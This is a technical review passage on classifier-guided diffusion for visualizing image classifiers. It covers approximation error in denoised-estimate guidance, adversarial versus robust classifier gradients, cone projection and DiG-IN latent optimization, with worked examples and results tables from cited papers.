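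Step 3 does more than bring the gradient to the right place. For a perfect denoiser, the derivative of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ has a known form:

```
∂x̂₀ / ∂xₜ = √ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · Cov[x₀ | xₜ]
```

Cov[x₀ | xₜ] is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by it keeps the directions in which those images differ and suppresses the rest. If the noisy image could still turn into a beach with coarse or fine sand, a gradient towards coarser sand is kept. The clean images have almost no variance along a scattered pattern that none of them plausibly contains, so the denoiser should remove most of that pattern from the gradient. A trained denoiser satisfies the formula only approximately.

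Some methods skip this backward pass. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, compute the gradient at x̂₀ and add it directly to the next image. This saves time and memory but loses the filtering.

### How large the approximation error is

Steering a clean-image classifier with x̂₀ involves a shortcut. The exact guidance term averages exp(β · a) over every clean image that could lie behind xₜ. The shortcut averages the images first and evaluates the unit once:

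```
exact:     ∇ log E[ exp(β · a(x₀)) | xₜ ]
shortcut:  ∇ β · a( E[x₀ | xₜ] )  =  β · ∇ a(x̂₀)
```

If the clean image could be a crab facing left or a crab facing right, x̂₀ is a blur of both, and the unit generally responds differently to the blur than to either crab. *Jensen's gap* is the difference between the average of a function's outputs and its output for the average input.

With the prior N(0, 1), one can calculate both terms by hand. Given xₜ, the clean value follows a normal distribution with mean √ᾱₜ · xₜ and variance 1 − ᾱₜ. For a(x) = x and β = 2, the exact term and the shortcut are both 2√ᾱₜ, so the shortcut leads to the correct N(2, 1). Jensen's gap isn't zero here, but it is the same for every xₜ, so its gradient is zero. Conversely, an estimate can be close to the right value everywhere and still have a poor gradient (*Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian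 Inversion*, 2025).

Now let a(x) = x², so that the unit responds to large values of either sign. The tilted distribution exists only for β below 0.5, and it is a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − 2β). The two guidance terms are

```
exact:     2β · ᾱₜ · xₜ / (1 − 2β · (1 − ᾱₜ))
shortcut:  2β · ᾱₜ · xₜ
```

The shortcut therefore supplies a fraction 1 − 2β(1 − ᾱₜ) of the correct pull. With β = 0.1, this is 82% when the image is 90% noise by variance (ᾱₜ = 0.1) and 98% when it is 10% noise. The table also gives the average activation of the finished samples for deterministic sampling with very many small steps, where the shortcut produces a variance of e^(2β).

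| β | Share of the true pull at 90% noise | Average activation, exact | Average activation, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 46% | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| 0.4 | 28% | 5.00 | 2.23 |

The shortcut's error matters little when guidance is weak, but the shortcut misses most of the intended effect when guidance is strong. Depending on the unit, it can make the guidance too strong or too weak. For example, the guidance is 18% too strong for a(x) = −x² with β = 0.1 and 90% noise.

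The shortcut was exact for the linear unit only because the prior was a single Gaussian. Photographs form many clusters, so a prior with two possible values, −1 and +1, is a closer model of them. With a(x) = x and β = 2 again, the shortcut pulls about twice as hard as it should when the noisy sample is equally likely to end at either value. If the sample already has a 98% chance of ending at −1, the shortcut supplies only about 15% of the correct pull towards +1, because the covariance in the formula above is small once the outcome is nearly settled. An image that has started to turn into the wrong object may therefore be very hard to redirect.

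No comparable calculation exists for a real image classifier because nobody knows the exact term. Chung and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error for measurements with Gaussian noise, and *HybridLinker* (2025), a paper on molecule design, restates it. The bound grows with the steepness of the measurement function and with the average distance between x̂₀ and the plausible clean images. Both are a problem for classifiers, whose outputs can change sharply with tiny changes to the input.

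One natural fix is to evaluate the unit on several guesses at the clean image and average the results. Loss-guided diffusion with Monte Carlo draws these guesses from a Gaussian around x̂₀. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that this fails for images. Gaussian samples in so many dimensions all lie far from their centre, so the guesses are x̂₀ with visible noise and probably include none of the relevant clean images.

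### Ordinary classifiers still give adversarial gradients

The exact formula assumes that the classifier's output on clean images is a good guide in every direction. This is false for an ordinary classifier, because some directions are adversarial. When Augustin and colleagues used guidance from an ordinary Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, to change the class of a ladybug photograph, the classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 0.99, but a person would hardly notice the change to the image. This happened even though they gave the classifier the denoised estimate, so denoising had not removed the adversarial part. Their solution also uses the gradient of an adversarially robust classifier.

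Shen and colleagues saw the same thing when generating images from scratch, using a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". They compared the classifier's loss at each step with its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. The loss fluctuated in the early steps and then fell quickly. It also fell to a low level in a run where the image did not show the class. A high activation on the finished image is therefore not enough to show that guidance worked.

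One experiment isolated the classifier gradients by removing the diffusion model and applying 1,000 gradient steps from each of several classifiers to a random background. The accumulated changes looked like the target class, such as a goldfinch, for a classifier trained on noisy images and for an adversarially robust classifier, but not for the ordinary ResNet-50.

One explanation is that noise smooths a classifier. If a loss never exceeds C, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ can't change faster than about 0.8 · C/σ per unit of distance, however jagged the original loss is. Training on noisy images gives a classifier roughly this averaged form. An ordinary classifier has no such limit, so a tiny step may change its output greatly.

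Since averaging over random noise would take too many copies of each image, Shen and colleagues average the gradient over ten random transformations of x̂₀, such as shifts, rescalings, colour changes and cut-out patches. With these transformations, the accumulated gradients of the ResNet-50 began to show the colour and shape of the target. Pixel-based feature visualization uses nearly the same technique. *TFG*, a 2024 framework that treats earlier training-free methods as special cases, averages over added Gaussian noise instead. According to *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026), very few noisy copies work almost as well as many, which suggests that the randomness helps more than an accurate average.

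### Step size

The guidance strength is hard to set because a classifier's gradient varies greatly in size between images, units and noise levels. Augustin and colleagues show this with an earlier method, Blended Diffusion, in which the user sets one weight for the classifier and another for keeping the image close to the original. They held the classifier's weight at 10 and raised the other from 100 to 1,000. The final confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.05 for a weasel turned into a guinea pig, but rose from 0.67 to 0.77 for a lynx turned into a cheetah. The classifier was adversarially robust, so cleaner gradients alone don't solve the problem. Their own method rescales the gradients at each step to avoid it.

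Shen and colleagues treat each guided step as a step of gradient descent on the classifier's loss, which explains why the right step size depends on both the classifier and the noise level. They set the length of the step to

```
step length = η · ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖ / ‖g‖
```

where η is a constant, so a weak gradient leads to a longer step. In one test, they guided a face generator towards faces turned to the left, although its unguided faces mostly turned to the right. With 50 sampling steps, an existing method called FreeDoM didn't manage this, and it did once they gave it the adaptive step size.

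This rule has a drawback for explaining a unit. The tilted distribution uses a fixed β, so an image's probability depends in a known way on how strongly it activates the unit. A rule that pushes harder when the unit responds weakly doesn't correspond to any single β. The images may be better, but we can't say which distribution they come from.

Together, the two changes moderately improved training-free guidance. With text as the target and an unconditional ImageNet diffusion model, the average image-text match score was 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM and 24.3 for the method that averages over Gaussian guesses. One version of CLIP guided the images and a larger version scored them, so that an adversarial pattern aimed at the guiding network would be less likely to get a high score. The two versions may still share some weaknesses.

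### Early steps and late steps

Guidance has to act early to decide what an image shows, since the first steps fix the layout and the later ones fill in detail. But guidance should be somewhat weak in the early steps. In the Gaussian example, the exact pull is β√ᾱₜ, so at 99% noise it is only a tenth of its final value. Errors in x̂₀ also hamper early guidance. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) attributes the drift of guided images away from realistic ones to these errors. Most diffusion models predict the noise, or a mixture of noise and image, and converting that prediction into x̂₀ magnifies early mistakes. Some newer models avoid this conversion by predicting the clean image directly.

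In tests on a benchmark of similar bird species and on style transfer, guided samples stayed realistic most reliably when the model predicted the clean image. Predicting the clean image directly removes the magnified error, but the prediction is still an average over possible images, so Jensen's gap remains.

Late in sampling, the guidance can fade for a different reason. The gradient of a class's log-probability is

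```
∇ log p(y | x) = ∇f_y(x) − Σᵢ p(i | x) · ∇fᵢ(x)
```

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. As the probability of y approaches 1, the sum becomes equal to ∇f_y and the two terms cancel. Ma and colleagues saw the gradient fade over the last 50 of 250 steps. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that among the quarter of samples on which the classifier was most confident, its confidence was almost perfect during most of the sampling, so for those images guidance stopped early.

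Ma and colleagues reduced the weight of the sum, which moves the objective from the probability towards the logit. This lowered FID from 6.20 to 5.27 at the best setting. Maximizing a logit or an inner neuron from the start also avoids the cancellation, but it has no natural stopping point, because a logit can keep growing.

### Measurements with ordinary classifiers

Ma and colleagues report the most favourable results for ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, guiding with an ordinary ResNet gave an FID of 8.61 when the network was given the noisy image and 7.17 when it was given x̂₀. A classifier trained on noisy images scored 8.27, so the ordinary network did better only when given x̂₀. The ordinary network was also better calibrated at high noise levels, meaning that its confidence more closely matched its accuracy. The noise-trained classifier was better calibrated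 only near the end of sampling. Replacing the ResNet's activation functions with a smoother version, which also changes its gradients, lowered FID further to 6.61.

With all their adjustments, and 50,000 images per method, the results were:

| Guidance | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 5.91 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 2.97 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.43 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2.36 |
| Ordinary ResNet-101 | 2.19 |

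Javid and colleagues later reached 2.13 by adding a term that keeps the classifier from becoming certain too soon.

These figures seem to contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that ordinary classifiers give worse gradients, but the experiments differ. The diffusion models used by Ma and colleagues and by Javid and colleagues already receive the class label, so the classifier only has to refine an image that would show the right object anyway. A classifier could also improve FID without contributing any recognizable content. The relevant case for explaining a classifier is a diffusion model that doesn't know the class.

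Training-free guidance gives much weaker results with unconditional diffusion models. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) tested this combination on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and counted how many images a classifier assigned to the requested class. In two of its comparisons, *TFG* succeeded for only 55.8% and 54.3% of images, with FID values of 114.1 and 77.5. A correction that keeps samples closer to realistic images raised the success rates to 61.5% and 84.4% and lowered FID to 102.7 and 47.1.

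Better sampling therefore recovers part of the loss. Shen and colleagues doubt that it can recover all of it, because they think no method can fully remove adversarial gradients without training.

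## Why do robust classifiers give better guidance?

An adversarially robust classifier is trained to keep its decision the same under small perturbations. Such classifiers tend to have *perceptually aligned gradients*: following the gradient towards a class adds features that people recognize as belonging to that class. Robust training removes much of the adversarial part of the gradient, which denoising and random transformations only weaken. But it also produces a different classifier, so images made using that classifier may not explain the one under study.

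### What following the gradient does to an image

The standard way to make a classifier robust is *adversarial training*. For each training image x with label y, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the perturbation δ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

```
δ ← project( δ + η · ∇ loss(x + δ, y) )
```

The projection shortens δ whenever it exceeds a set length. After a few such steps, the classifier trains on x + δ with the correct label.

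The same attack can test for aligned gradients if it targets a chosen class and is allowed to change the image much more. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) allows changes of length up to 40 for ImageNet images with colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of length 40 alters every value by about 0.1. The attack produced a grainy version of the original photograph with an ordinary network, but visible features of the target class with an adversarially trained one, even though it used no smoothness penalty or generative model.

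Earlier work had already found this effect in adversarially trained networks. Kaur and colleagues asked whether it also appears when robustness comes from another method, *randomized smoothing*, which averages a network's scores over noisy copies of the image:

```
f̂(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ],   ε ~ N(0, σ²I)
```

A smoothed classifier averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of an image x. This average changes slowly as x changes, so the smoothed classifier's decision provably stays the same within a certain distance of x. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images was smoothed with σ = 0.5, and each gradient was estimated from 20 noisy copies. The resulting images also resembled the target class. When the search started from a random blur instead of a photograph, the images often lacked overall coherence, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. With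 σ = 1, the images tended to show a single object, and with σ = 0.25, features were scattered over the picture.

These results come from visual inspection, without a numerical score, but they suggest that robust classifiers in general have aligned gradients. Smoothness is probably only part of the reason, because a smooth function can still have a gradient that points in a meaningless direction.

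### Ordinary training leaves part of the gradient free

Ordinary training rewards correct outputs on the training images but does not directly constrain the classifier's gradients around them. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that one can change these gradients arbitrarily without affecting the classifier's loss or accuracy.

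The simplest way to change a classifier's gradients without changing its softmax probabilities is to add the same function of the image to every logit. Each logit's gradient then changes by the gradient of the added function, which affects any method that maximizes a logit. The gradient of a log-probability stays the same because the added parts cancel, but a small ripple in a single logit can alter it. A sine ripple with amplitude 0.001 and period 0.001 hardly changes any probability, yet its slope reaches about 6.

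Kawar and colleagues argue that adversarial training closes this loophole. The attack follows the classifier's gradient, so any change to the gradient also changes the training loss. However, this doesn't show that training favours meaningful gradients, because a misleading gradient can lower the loss by making the attack fail.

### The off-manifold account

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a thin curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A small change can move an image along this surface, towards another plausible image, or off it, towards an implausible one.

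Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in every natural image. The classifiers f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ and g(x) = x₁ then give the same outputs on natural images, so they have the same loss in ordinary training. But the gradient of f is (1, 10), and 99% of its squared length points off the manifold of natural images. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change the output of f by about 1, compared with 0.1 for g.

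Srinivas and colleagues prove that this correspondence is general. They add small random noise to an image and measure what fraction of the resulting change in output comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. As the noise shrinks toward zero, this fraction approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. A classifier therefore ignores small off-manifold noise exactly when its gradients lie along the manifold.

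The theorem does not explain why robust training should favour gradients along the data manifold, since its penalties treat all directions alike. The reason seems to be that the penalties conflict with accuracy only in some directions. Suppose the training objective also penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which is 1 + 100 in the example. Shrinking the coefficient 10 does not reduce accuracy, because x₂ is always zero, but shrinking the coefficient of x₁ weakens the classifier's response to the feature it needs. The penalty therefore removes the off-manifold part first. Srinivas and colleagues argue this informally and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for real networks.

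They tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. On-manifold sensitivity fell only under very strong training, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

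They also compared each network's gradients with the score of a diffusion model conditioned on the class, using a similarity measure that matches human judgements fairly well. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level and then declined. It also rose with robustness for pretrained robust networks on full-size ImageNet, and excessively robust networks on a 64-pixel version showed the same decline. So the most robust classifier does not necessarily give the best guidance.

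Comparing a classifier's gradient with the class-conditional score is an imperfect test of how well the gradient will work for guidance. That score includes the diffusion model's unconditional score, so a gradient can resemble it partly by making images more realistic, which the diffusion model already does.

The account also predicts which parts of an image should appear in the gradient. If the background carries no information about the class, an ideal classifier's gradient is zero there. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. With many varied classes, though, the background often does carry information, as sand does for fiddler crabs. Even an ideal classifier would then have a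 gradient there, so aligned gradients can show spurious features.

Guidance through the denoised estimate isn't enough to fix an ordinary classifier's gradient in practice, as shown by the ladybug that the classifier came to label a "weevil" without any visible change. Backpropagating through a perfect denoiser would suppress the off-manifold part of the gradient, meaning the directions in which plausible images don't vary. But real denoisers are imperfect, and the classifier never trained on images as blurry as the early estimates. Some directions that matter to an ordinary classifier may also lie along the manifold and still mean nothing to a person.

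### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the opposite direction. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their objective adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

```
loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_c ( 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g_c(x) ) )
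```

The sum runs over all classes c, f_c is the logit of class c, and g_c(x) is a target direction that should make x look more like class c. The term rewards gradients that point in the target direction, regardless of their length.

The target directions can be crude, such as the direction from x to the average training image of class c. A better-founded version uses a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(c|x) equals the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score, so a diffusion model can supply the gradient an ideal classifier should have. The noise level has to be moderate because at high noise the directions have little to do with x, and at low noise the two scores are almost identical.

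Ganz and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, allowing perturbations of length 0.5. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Aligned to diffusion gradients | 78.6 | 55.4 | 85.8 | 61.0 |
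| Adversarial | 86.8 | 60.8 | 72.8 | 43.0 |

Raising λ made the gradients look more aligned and the classifier more robust. Adding the alignment term to adversarial training improved robustness further, by 0.9 percentage points for a ResNet-18 and 2.2 for a larger network trained with a different method. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) reports a similar gain for a text classifier.

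The off-manifold account would predict this result. Target directions that consist of image content leave little room for off-manifold slope, and the theorem equates having little such slope with off-manifold robustness. The evidence is still narrower than the paper's title. It shows that training for alignment brings robustness on three small datasets, but it doesn't show that every classifier with good-looking gradients is robust. The logit trick can add a good-looking gradient to a classifier without changing any of its decisions, so aligned gradients alone don't prove that a picture is faithful.

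*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) relates a network's robust accuracy to the dimension of the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including inputs that people wouldn't recognize as anything. It also notes that robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks. Lower confidence may help guidance, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

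*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a generative model to reconstruct a classifier's private training data. These attacks work better when more of the classifier's gradient lies in directions the generator can follow. Robust classifiers have more of their gradient in these directions, so they are easier to visualize but also leak more about their training images.

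### Guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier

Kawar and colleagues combined adversarial training with the noise-aware classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol. An existing robust classifier would not do, because their sampler feeds the classifier noisy images. Their training procedure has four steps:

1. Take a training image and add noise for a randomly chosen diffusion step.
2. Attack the noisy image with at most seven PGD steps, within a distance of 0.5.
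3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong.
4. Train the classifier on the attacked image with the correct label.

Without the early stop, heavy noise combined with a full attack could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training. The classifier had the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol's and trained for 240,000 iterations on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels.

The comparison used 50,000 images per method and a diffusion model that receives the class label. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall measures diversity.

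| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-aware classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-aware classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust classifier improved FID only slightly and reduced diversity. Ma and colleagues got a better FID by applying an ordinary ResNet-50 to the denoised estimate, so robustness is not necessary for a good FID. FID may also favour ordinary classifiers, because their guidance may partly act as an adversarial attack on the network used to compute FID, which would improve the score without improving the pictures.

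Kawar and colleagues therefore also had people compare 200 pairs of images, each pair generated with the same class and starting noise. Evaluators chose the image that was more realistic and better matched the class name. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest were for no difference. The robust classifier won the majority vote in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary one in 31.5%. In some of the pairs that the ordinary classifier won, its images had better lighting, colour or focus.

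The best guidance strength was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Kawar and colleagues see this as agreement with theory, in which 1 is the correct value. But Bayes' rule gives that value only for a diffusion model that isn't given the class label, and this one was. Because the diffusion model had the label, the survey also provides little evidence about how well a robust classifier can create a recognizable object without one.

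Augustin and colleagues provide better evidence on that. With guidance from a robust ResNet-50, their class-unconditional diffusion model turned the ladybug into a recognizable weevil. Researchers still use robust guidance. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on generative models, uses adversarial training for its guiding classifier and cites Kawar and colleagues.

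### Stabilizing an ordinary classifier instead

Robust classifiers would be less important for guidance if an ordinary classifier's gradients could be cleaned up during sampling. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried this without a helper network in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*. They use "robust" to mean trained on noisy images, not adversarially trained.

They first trained small classifiers to recognize women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The accuracy of the ordinary classifier fell to chance before a quarter of the noising steps had passed. Giving it the denoised estimate restored most of the accuracy, but its gradient still changed much more from one step to the next than the gradient of the noise-trained classifier. They therefore replaced the gradient g at each step with a running average v:

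```
v ← 0.99 · v + 0.01 · g
```

The average starts at zero, so guidance is weak in the first steps, when the gradient is least reliable.

On CelebA, guidance failed completely when the ordinary classifier was applied to the noisy images. With the denoised estimate and the running average, the generated images had an FID of 13.9 against real photographs of the target class, better than with the noise-trained classifier. On artificial images of sports balls, the share recognized as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%, and the FID against real baseball images fell from 155 to 18.5. For larger faces from an existing diffusion model, the classifier accepted more than 99% of the images.

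The FID values are more informative than the acceptance rates, because acceptance was determined by the guiding classifier, which would also accept an adversarial pattern. The tasks have only two or three classes, so a randomly generated image already has a good chance of belonging to the target class. Averaging over steps removes only the parts of the gradient that change from step to step, so an adversarial direction that persisted through the run would remain. The method is attractive for explanation because every gradient comes from the classifier under study, but it still needs a test on a task like ImageNet.

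### Cone projection: borrowing a robust model's gradient

Augustin and colleagues wanted to explain ordinary ImageNet classifiers, whose gradients gave no visible changes. They used *cone projection*, which moves a robust classifier's gradient close to the gradient of the classifier being explained. Here g is the gradient of the explained classifier's log-probability for the target class, and h is the same gradient for the robust classifier, both computed through the denoised estimate. The method projects h onto the cone of directions within an angle α of g. The published setting is α = 30°.

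```
u = cos α · g/‖g‖ + sin α · h⊥/‖h⊥‖

result = h             if the angle between g and h is at most α
result = (u · h) · u   otherwise
```

Here h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g, so u is the direction on the cone's edge that is nearest to h.

If the explained classifier's gradient is g = (1, 0) and the robust classifier's gradient is h = (0, 1), the unit vector 30° from g towards h is u = (cos 30°, sin 30°) ≈ (0.87, 0.5). Since u · h = 0.5, projecting h onto u gives (0.43, 0.25). A small step in this direction raises the explained classifier's log-probability, because the first coordinate is positive, and also moves the image partly in the direction that the robust classifier favours.

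For α below 90°, the formula as printed does not always give an ascent direction for the explained classifier, although Augustin and colleagues state that it does. The table shows the result for g = (1, 0) and α = 30° as h, with length 1, turns away from g. The update rescales the result to length 1 before using it, as the third column shows.

| Angle between g and h | Result | After rescaling | Explained classifier's score |
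|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | (0.94, 0.34) | rises |
| 60° | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.87, 0.50) | rises |
| 90° | (0.43, 0.25) | (0.87, 0.50) | rises |
| 120° | (0, 0) | undefined | unchanged |
| 150° | (−0.43, −0.25) | (−0.87, −0.50) | falls |

When the angle exceeds 90° + α, the factor u · h becomes negative, which reverses the step. The nearest point of the cone is then its tip, the zero vector, but the printed formula omits this case. The rescaling makes the error worse because it turns a reversed step of any size into a full-size one. Replacing (u · h) · u with u would make the claim true for every angle except exactly 180°, where h⊥ is zero.

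The error probably matters little in practice. Two unrelated directions in the 196,608 colour values of a 256 by 256 image almost always lie within half a degree of 90°. The two gradients are somewhat related because both pass through the same denoiser, but an angle above 120° would require strong disagreement between the classifiers. Even a correct ascent direction guarantees a higher score only if the step is small enough. The full update also includes a pull towards the original photograph, which can cancel the gain.

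### Part of the picture comes from another model

If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, rescaling makes every guided step equal to u. At 30°, the explained classifier then supplies cos² 30° = 75% of the step's squared length and the robust classifier supplies 25%. These percentages don't measure each classifier's visible effect. The explained classifier's gradient alone produces hardly any visible change, so most of the visible features may come from the robust classifier's 25%.

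An experiment by Augustin and colleagues supports this reading. They tried cones from 1° to 50° on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier. At 15° or less, where the robust classifier supplies at most 7% of the squared length, the pictures often showed no features of the target class. From 30° upwards, all of them showed such features. The researchers chose 30° to stay as close as possible to the explained classifier while still getting visible features, so the setting reflects how much the pictures need the robust classifier.

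In another experiment, they paired three ordinary classifiers with three robust ones (a ResNet and two vision transformers). Changing the robust model altered the pictures about as little as changing the random seed. The choice of robust model therefore seems to matter little, but all three had similar adversarial training, and any bias they share would appear in every picture. *DiG-IN* found that robust models are biased towards shape, and cone projection could pass this bias on to pictures made to explain a classifier that lacks it.

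There is also evidence that the explained classifier has some influence on the pictures. The robust ResNet-50 adds text to pictures of the class "Granny Smith", but the cone-projected pictures for ConvNeXt and the Swin transformer don't contain this text. If the pictures reflected only the robust model, the text should have appeared in them too. A more direct test would replace g with a random direction at every step. If the target class still appeared, its features would have to come from the robust model or the diffusion model.

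A simpler alternative is to study a robust classifier directly, as Singla and Feizi did. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, mainly show pictures of units from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because those from ordinary networks are often hard to read. The pictures then come from the network being explained, but that network is less accurate. In their ImageNet tests, it classified 61.2% of images correctly, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A spurious feature found in the robust network may also be absent from the ordinary one that people would deploy.

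Another option is to use the robust network only to measure distance. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to define which changes to an image count as small, and explains the decision of a separate classifier. The robust network influences the route from the original image to the altered one, so its biases can still affect the picture.

Cone projection also takes more computation. On one type of graphics processor, six pictures took five minutes with it and three without it. It requires a robust classifier for the same classes, which exists for ImageNet but often not for a specialized dataset. Augustin and colleagues suggest looking for another way to clean the ordinary gradient.

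## What changes when the diffusion model's inputs are optimized instead?

Step-by-step guidance shows the classifier a guess at the finished image, and many of its problems come from that guess. The alternative is to let the diffusion model finish the image, show the classifier the result, and adjust the inputs of the run until the result activates the unit more strongly. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) does this with the starting noise, mainly to generate better images. DiG-IN (Augustin and colleagues) also adjusts the text conditioning, and uses the images to investigate classifiers. It doesn't need a classifier trained on noisy images or the robust helper from the group's earlier method.

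### The objective and the search

The deterministic DDIM run has three inputs: the starting noise z_T, the text conditioning C and the *null text* ∅, which is the encoding of the empty prompt. They fix the final latent z₀ and, through the decoder D, the image. DiG-IN gives every denoising step its own copy of C and ∅ and solves

```
max over z_T, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T of   −L( D( z₀(z_T, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T) ) )
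```

L can be any differentiable loss on the finished image. For a neuron it is minus the activation. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw z_T at random, encode a starting prompt, and copy its conditioning and the null text to every step.
2. Run the DDIM sampler for 20 or 25 steps and decode the result.
3. Cut 16 random crops from the image, add a little Gaussian noise to each, and average the loss over them.
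4. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step to the inputs.
5. Update the inputs with Adam, a standard optimizer, and return to step 2.

The loop runs 15 times in the experiments that compare classifiers and 20 times in those that edit photographs.

Optimizing the inputs can involve more variables than optimizing the pixels directly. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, z_T has 16,384 numbers for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and each copy of the conditioning or the null text has 59,136. With separate copies of both for each of 25 steps, that makes almost 3 million free variables, compared with 786,432 colour values in the image. Realism therefore has to come from how these variables affect the image. Let J be the derivative of the image with respect to all the inputs, and g the classifier's gradient on the image. A small gradient step changes the inputs by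 η · Jᵀg, so the image changes by about η · J Jᵀg. This product removes from g any pixel pattern that no small change of the inputs can produce. Denoising filters the gradient similarly in step-by-step guidance, but here J covers the complete run. The classifier also receives the finished image, so Jensen's gap does not arise.

Augustin and colleagues found that the diffusion model usually steered the search towards meaningful changes, but random crops and noise still helped. For example, a ViT's raw gradient towards "goldfinch" on a photograph of a house finch was noisy and not centred on the bird. Averaging over 32 crops moved it onto the bird, and adding a little noise (σ = 0.05) localized it further, but noise with σ = 0.5 made the gradient too coarse to use.

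The step sizes suggest that changes to the text inputs account for most of the change in the image. In the classifier comparisons, the step size is 0.00025 for the starting noise and 0.025 for the text inputs. Adam changes each number by roughly its step size per update, so 15 updates move an entry of the noise by at most about 0.004, which is small compared with the entries' standard deviation of 1. An entry of the text inputs can move by almost 0.4. Still, a tiny change coordinated across the noise's 16,384 entries might have a visible effect.

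### Memory and computing time

Backpropagation normally stores the internal activations of every layer at every denoising step. Wallace and colleagues estimate that this would take nearly a terabyte of memory for 50 steps with state-of-the-art diffusion models. DiG-IN avoids this with *gradient checkpointing*, which discards the activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass by rerunning one denoising step at a time.

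Wallace and colleagues rejected checkpointing because, with strictly constant memory, it multiplies the computation for each backward pass by the number of steps. This matters less if the program saves the latent after each step, because 25 latents take less than 2 megabytes and each denoising step then needs only one extra evaluation.

The method still requires a lot of computation. Classifier-free guidance evaluates the network twice per step, so 25 steps take 50 evaluations, and checkpointing repeats them. Over 15 updates, this comes to 1,500 evaluations and 750 backward passes, compared with 50 evaluations for an ordinary image. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as an evaluation, one DiG-IN picture takes about as long as 60 ordinary ones, leaving aside the decoder and the classifier. Augustin and colleagues describe the amount of computation as a drawback and suggest using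 distilled diffusion models, which generate images in one to eight steps.

### Optimizing only the starting noise

Wallace and colleagues' method, DOODL (direct optimization of diffusion latents), saves memory by making the sampler reversible. It keeps two copies of the latent, x and y, and updates each one with the noise prediction from the other:

```
x′ = a · x + b · ε_θ(y)
y′ = a · y + b · ε_θ(x′)
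```

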